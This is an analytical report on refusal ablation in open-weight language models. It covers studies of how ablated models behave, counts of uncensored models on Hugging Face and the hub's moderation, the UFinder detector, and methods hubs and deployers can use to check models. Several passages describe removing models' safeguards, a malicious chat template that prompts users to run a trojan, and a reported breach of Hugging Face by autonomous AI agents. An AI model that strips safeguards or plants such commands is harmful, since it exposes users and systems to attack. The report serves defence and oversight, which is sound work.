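Both ablated models were more optimistic than their originals in both rising and falling markets, and in 16 of the 18 weeks. The extra optimism did not add forecasting skill, since no version beat holding the shares. Confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen.

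The optimism result deserves the most weight because it was the only one of three preregistered predictions that the data confirmed. The second prediction, a fall in very low confidence scores, failed because the models almost never gave such scores. The third concerned words of doubt, but the researcher fixed the word list only after the experiment had begun. The study also used one task, one language (Polish) and models from one maker, whose exact procedure isn't public. It had no comparison edit that removed some other direction, so it can't show whether the loss of the refusal direction or another part of the procedure caused the shift.

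Li and colleagues tested whether ablation helps or hinders legitimate security work by comparing original and ablated versions of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B on finding and repairing software flaws. In the main repair test, they gave both Gemma models 59 known Java vulnerabilities, with three prompt wordings for each, making 177 tasks per model. One wording asked for an ordinary code review, one said the user had authorisation, and one used security terms such as "exploitability".

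| Stage reached | Original Gemma | Ablated Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable answer | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Patch applied to the code | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Patched program compiled | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| Known attack blocked | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| All tests passed | 2 of 177 | 6 of 177 |

The difference between the two models depended mostly on how the request was worded. The original model produced a usable answer in 54% of cases with the ordinary request and 18% with the other two wordings, while the ablated model produced one in 68% of cases with every wording. There were too few fully successful repairs to establish a difference.

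When the request used neutral wording, the original model was at least as good at completing repairs. It completed two Java repairs, 6 of 71 Python repairs, and 7 of 65 C and C++ repairs, compared with one, 5, and 4 for the ablated model. Ablation helped more consistently with locating vulnerable lines. In 2,100 attempts per model, the ablated Qwen's first guess was right 6.95% of the time, compared with 4.10% for the original, and the ablated Gemma's was right 10.10% of the time, compared with 9.00%. All these rates are too low for either version to be a dependable tool.

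Li and colleagues tested quantised files that others had published. The two files in the Qwen pair came from different uploaders, so some of the difference could come from how each uploader prepared the file. This problem had already produced a misleading result in a pilot for *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. Different tools had quantised the original and ablated models, and the ablated one appeared to have stopped expressing doubt. In the later experiment with unquantised files, the ablated Gemma reported slightly less confidence than the original.

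## How model hubs and deployers can use these checks

A model hub may host millions of repositories and can look closely at only a few, while a company that wants to build on an open-weight model usually has one candidate and can spend a day on it. Refusal checks can help both, but they add little for the thousands of models whose uploaders already say the refusals have been removed.

### The supply of uncensored models

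The most detailed count is by 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The company, which works on AI security, looked at repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is a folder of files for one model or dataset, so the same weights can sit in several. The researchers searched for 43 strong keywords and 12 that depend on context, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the 17,727 results:

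| Category | Repositories |
| --- | --- |
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False hits from the search | 5,367 |

GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure precision (the share of counted models that belong in the count) or recall (the share of qualifying models they found), so the error rate of the totals is unknown. At least one smaller figure looks wrong. Uncensored models reportedly make up 6% of one uploader's output, but the 364 counted are only about 1.4% of that uploader's 26,000 or more models.

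Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and the owner of one claims to be on the same team as the largest account's owner. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the other originals average about two. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before a tool that automates ablation came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

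Other researchers counted different things and got different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,598 uncensored models in July 2025, including some that never had safety training. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, counting only models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a removal tool. All four counts start from names, tags and descriptions, so they can't show how many models have lost their refusals without any mention of it.

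### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy doesn't settle whether uncensored models are allowed. The most relevant clause prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, an archive of online services' terms, reproduces it in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes another clause, which lets Hugging Face act against other kinds of content if advances in AI create new risks.

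Hugging Face's policy, as last captured by ConductAtlas on 21 October 2026, is dated 10 April 2025. Hugging Face can remove content or disable access to it, and can suspend or close accounts. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email or go to a certified dispute settlement body. Before uploading, users must take steps to reduce the risk that their content could help generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas associates this duty with users in Australia.

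None of these clauses mentions refusal, so whether a model violates them depends largely on how a moderator reads the word "designed". Lin and colleagues treat any upload of an uncensored model as a violation, but Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks.

Hugging Face's decisions suggest that it considers how uploaders advertise their models, though not consistently. In early October 2026 it took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another ablated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other uploaders also marketed models for offensive security, and one claimed to have tested its model by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when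 Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

Enforcement seems to depend largely on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, where the person reporting it explains why. For *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer asked about a different kind of model, tools for making fake sexual images. Hugging Face's head of communications said its team was always working to identify violations and encouraged people to report them, but she didn't answer a further question about proactive measures.

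Hugging Face also has a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, which it says adds a pop-up warning that visitors can click through to see the repository as normal. The tag doesn't show that a moderator has ruled against the model. Lin and colleagues found it on 1,916 of their 11,598 models (16.5%) and took it as a sign that Hugging Face had identified those models as violating its policy, but that reading is doubtful.

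GitHub, which hosts software, allows content with both harmful and legitimate uses and supports publishing material for research into vulnerabilities. According to GitHub, moderators applying its rules on AI tools for synthetic media should look at a project's configuration, marketing and documentation. If a model hub's rule also depends on purpose, a weight or activation check can provide only part of the evidence. It can show that somebody removed refusal from a model, but not whether they did so to help people break into computers.

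### Finding models by their names and relatives

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models without running most of them. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and the researchers estimate that each takes at least 10 minutes to install, so installing them all on one machine would take more than 13 years. Searching model descriptions is much faster, but many are incomplete. For example, one Mistral derivative's card had no safety information, but its metadata listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content. When the researchers later sent the model 55 harmful prompts, it answered about 93% without a refusal phrase.

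Their tool, UFinder, uses these connections between models and datasets. It builds a graph in which every model and dataset is a node, with links to the models and datasets from which its maker derived it. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers, turns each node's description and listed parents into a vector. A graph attention network then updates each node using its neighbours:

h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

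Here hᵤ is the vector of neighbour u, W is a matrix that the network learns, and αᵥᵤ is the learned weight given to neighbour u when updating node v. A classifier uses the updated vector to label the node. If we simplify each vector to a single score from 0 (safety-trained) to 1 (uncensored), a model with an uninformative card might score 0.5, its parent 0.9 and its training dataset 1. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the parent and dataset raise the model's score to 0.1 + 0.36 + 0.4, or 0.86.

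The researchers tested three ways of reading metadata on 2,436 models, half of them labelled uncensored:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Searching for keywords | 74.18% |
| Asking Llama 3.3 70B to judge the metadata | 85.43% |
| UFinder | 98.85% |

These accuracies are not comparable with Hurtado's 89%, because he labelled models as uncensored based on their answers. Lin and colleagues took their uncensored examples from a directory of such models and from Hugging Face tags, and their safety-trained examples from official releases whose descriptions mentioned safety training. The 98.85% accuracy therefore measures how often UFinder's labels match what people wrote about the models. The wording of model cards caused some errors, such as labelling Llama 3.2 1B uncensored because Meta's card warns about risky outputs.

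The researchers also tested some models' behaviour and confirmed that all 84 in the uncensored group were uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the harmful prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 safety-trained models. However, only 48 of the 84 appear to be a random sample of UFinder's results, with 12 for each of four ways of making an uncensored model. The others seem to be the parent models of those 48. Even with no errors in the 48, up to about 6% of UFinder's uncensored labels could be wrong. They didn't test a random sample of the roughly 5,500 models that UFinder cleared, so its miss rate is unknown.

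UFinder is also more useful than a weight comparison for finding models that don't refuse, while a comparison is better for finding out whether somebody altered a model. The most downloaded model on UFinder's list is the base version of Mistral 7B, with almost 20 million downloads, and several GPT-Neo models are close behind. These models had no refusals to remove, because their developers never trained them to refuse. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, the official release that barely refuses, is third with 10.5 million. A weight comparison would show no change in any of them.

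### What opening the weights adds

When a model's name includes "abliterated", scanning it mostly confirms the label. The scan may also show that the edit failed, as seems to have happened with most of the 14 models that Hurtado excluded because they still refused. Scanning is most useful for finding models whose labels are missing or wrong, and files that aren't the release they are presented as.

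Attackers have already used a trusted company's name to spread malware through a model hub. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word and contained a script that installed password-stealing software. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though its makers had probably inflated the download count. Security researchers at HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script, at least one of them posing as an uncensored Gemma.

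Neither that case nor another in November 2026 involved removed refusals. In the second, described in the Russian-language article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), attackers appended a Windows program to a model file, after the weights. They also altered the chat template so that every answer would begin with a command to run the program. The model otherwise behaved normally. A security researcher who examined 3.27 million public repositories found five malicious ones, two of which belonged to this campaign. A refusal scan would probably have passed these models, so hubs and deployers need a malware check as well.

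The cases show that users will trust a copied description, but there is no published estimate of how often somebody swaps a safety-trained model's weights for stripped ones under the same name. Stripped models are probably rare among ordinary, unlabelled uploads, so most of the flags a hub raises when scanning those uploads could be false.

Checking the weights can also provide information that uploaders leave out. 10a Labs found that 21% of the original uncensored models, or about 730, had no metadata showing how their makers had removed refusals. A check for rank-one changes could identify many of the plain ablations in that group.

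### A hub's triage

A hub can save time by running the quickest checks first. Suppose somebody uploads what they describe as a German fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The hub first compares the file hashes with its list of signed releases. If they match, there is no weight difference to compute. The hub still scans the rest of the repository, including the chat template, for malicious code. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that Hugging Face already scans for malware through a company called Protect AI and shows users the results.

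If the hashes don't match, the hub reads the name, tags and card. If the uploader states in the card that refusals were removed, the hub can send the model straight to whoever applies the content policy. Otherwise the hub finds the most likely parent among its trusted releases and compares the weights, which doesn't require running the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 24 matrices that count towards E1 hold about 0.9 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters, so the hub reads about 1.8 GB from each model instead of 16 GB, and an ordinary processor can do the arithmetic.

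Rounding can hide an ablation in compressed copies, which make up about two thirds of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted. The hub could therefore scan the full-precision original once and apply the result to its copies, after checking from the weights that each copy came from that original. If the hub later removed the original under its policy, these links between the original and its copies would help it find the copies. It could also use scan results instead of card descriptions as the starting labels for a graph like UFinder's, though no one has tested this combination.

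An upload with a concentrated weight change then goes on to the activation check, which needs a GPU. If the harmful-benign gap has also shrunk, the hub sends the model about 20 harmful requests, has a guard model judge the answers, and does the same with the parent. The table applies Messenger's time estimates and the installation time from Lin and colleagues to 10,000 uploads:

| Step | Time per model | Time for 10,000 models |
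| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation scan | 10 to 40 seconds | 28 to 111 hours |
| 20 harmful requests | 2 to 3 minutes | 333 to 500 hours |
| HarmBench | 30 to 60 minutes | 5,000 to 10,000 hours |
| Installing the model | At least 10 minutes | At least 1,667 hours |

A hub that has to install every model would spend most of its scanning time on installation. Scanning all 10,000 models would take at least 1,695 hours including installation, while sending each one 20 harmful requests would take at least 2,000. Hubs already store the files, so their installation time may be shorter. The weight comparison saves more time, because models that pass it don't need to be installed. Because E1 can miss the removal of several directions, the hub should still run the later checks on a random sample of the cleared models.

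Messenger's times come from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, run on a data-centre GPU, and may not apply to larger models. According to 10a Labs, 41% of the uncensored repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is within the range Messenger tested. But the models that Stokel-Walker found marketed for cyberattacks derive from GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model, and neither Messenger nor Hurtado tested any GLM model or a full-size DeepSeek one.

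If a flag leads to a review, as Hurtado recommends, the reviewer needs the name of the reference model, the scores, and the answers from both models. If the model is stripped and its card doesn't mention this, the reviewer can ask the uploader to correct the card before considering removal. That would suit an uploader who weakened refusal by accident through ordinary fine-tuning. The hub should move faster when the uploader presents a stripped model as an official release, because the false identity is itself a reason to act.

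A hub can also make its flags more reliable by first scanning repositories whose names resemble an official release, whose downloads are rising fast, or whose files were replaced after publication. Nobody has measured how common stripped models are in any of these groups.

### A deployer's intake check

A company choosing one model gains little from the scan's speed. Even an hour on HarmBench is short compared with the time needed to build a product, so the company can run every check. Unlike a hub, it needs to know whether the model refuses enough for its product, and even an unaltered official release can refuse too little.

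Suppose the company wants to use a 4-bit copy of a customer-service fine-tune, also made from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Before loading anything, it checks the files for hidden programs and compares the chat template with the developer's. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* reports that the researcher who found the five malicious repositories has published a tool that checks for hidden programs without running the model and can write a clean copy of the file with the original weights. The company should also avoid running scripts from the repository. According to The Hacker News, the script in the fake OpenAI case fetched its instructions from a public website, so the attackers could change what it did without changing the repository. A hash recorded at intake would not have revealed such a change.

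Next, the company downloads the reference from Meta, verifies its signature or published hash if there is one, and checks that it has the chat model and not the base model. It compresses the reference in the same way as the candidate, so that some of the rounding noise cancels. It then measures the weight difference and the activation gap along the reference's refusal direction. Two hypothetical results show how it might read the scores alongside the answers to 20 harmful requests:

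| Measure | First candidate | Second candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Activation gap ratio ρ | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Harmful requests answered, candidate | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmful requests answered, reference | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The first candidate looks like an ordinary LoRA fine-tune. It has a concentrated weight change, but its activation gap and behaviour are close to the reference's. The second has probably lost its refusals through ablation, and the company should reject it or ask the uploader for an explanation. The first candidate may still be too permissive, since it answered 12 of 20 harmful requests. If so, the company would have to choose another model or add a guard model, even if nobody tampered with this one.

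The behavioural test should use the product's own system prompt, template and languages. The company should then repeat it without the system prompt to see how much of the refusal depends on that prompt. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a customer-service model shouldn't refuse ordinary questions. A person should read the borderline answers. The company should record the hash of the exact files it tested and repeat the checks whenever it changes the model, template or precision.

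### Models behind an API

A customer who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface (API) receives only text, so they can't run any of the internal checks. The text also depends on everything the provider puts around the model. A strict input filter can block most harmful requests to a stripped model, and a system prompt may make an intact model comply more often. The customer can't tell these influences apart, and the provider can change any of them without notice.

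10a Labs describes Venice.ai, which offers 144 models through one API, including mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini and others that are explicitly uncensored. Venice commissioned one of the uncensored models from the maker of the Dolphin series and reports that it refuses only 2.2% of requests. Because the weights are public, anyone can download that model and compare it with the Mistral model it came from. But the comparison would not prove that Venice's servers run the same weights, which would require the provider to use something like hardware attestation.

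Many people use these models without seeing the models' names. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications built on uncensored models, and 110 of the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub mention Telegram, where people can chat with a bot. These users can check a service only by asking it questions and judging the answers.

Developers who build such applications can still run the checks, but they may not get their models from Hugging Face. 10a Labs found that 43% of the GitHub applications that use uncensored models mention Ollama, a registry and program for running models locally, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues traced a third of the uncensored models they studied to five other platforms. Scanning at one hub would not cover many of the places where developers find these models, unless the other registries used the same checks or accepted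 the hub's results.

### Whether hubs should host uncensored models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a widely used tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that ablation "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. He also claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Chinese-language article *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about the free distribution of unrestricted models but accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

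After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an analyst from an attacker. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформа Hugging Face зазнала кібератаки, повністю керованої автономними AI-агентами* reports that the staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* quotes co-founder Thomas Wolf telling a conference in Helsinki that safety restrictions had prevented the use of the closed system.

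This is good evidence for letting defenders run open-weight models that they can adapt. It is weaker evidence for hosting uncensored ones, because neither account suggests that anyone had removed GLM 5.2's refusals. The repair tests by Li and colleagues are more direct evidence on that question, because the ablated Gemma gave usable answers to security-worded requests far more often than the original did.

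George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called ablated models "certainly problematic" and warned that anyone, whatever their intent, can now use capabilities close to those of the best models. According to 何, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks and that makers lose control of a model once they release it. The risk grows as open-weight models improve. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

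The two sides disagree mainly about how much hosting matters. Woodward accepts that a determined criminal can remove a model's refusals without help, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everybody. Evidence from 10a Labs gives him some support. The number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, about when Ollama made such models easier to install and months before the tool that sped up their production appeared. Developers seem to respond more to easy access than to the number of models available, although the timing alone can't prove the cause.

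It is harder to establish how much harm these applications do. 10a Labs classified 411 of 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, but its definition is broader than hacking or fraud and includes content that exploits the absence of safeguards. The other 75% could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of about seven each, so many may have few users.

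Andrew Arditi, whose research made ablation possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. He would like a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost every restriction removed, and he wants research into ways of customising a model without stripping all its safeguards. A hub could also take a middle course by keeping the model online, adding a verified label that refusals are missing, and requiring users to accept conditions before downloading. But the conditions would apply only to that repository. Other accounts could copy the model without them, and 10a Labs counted more than twice as many copies as originals.
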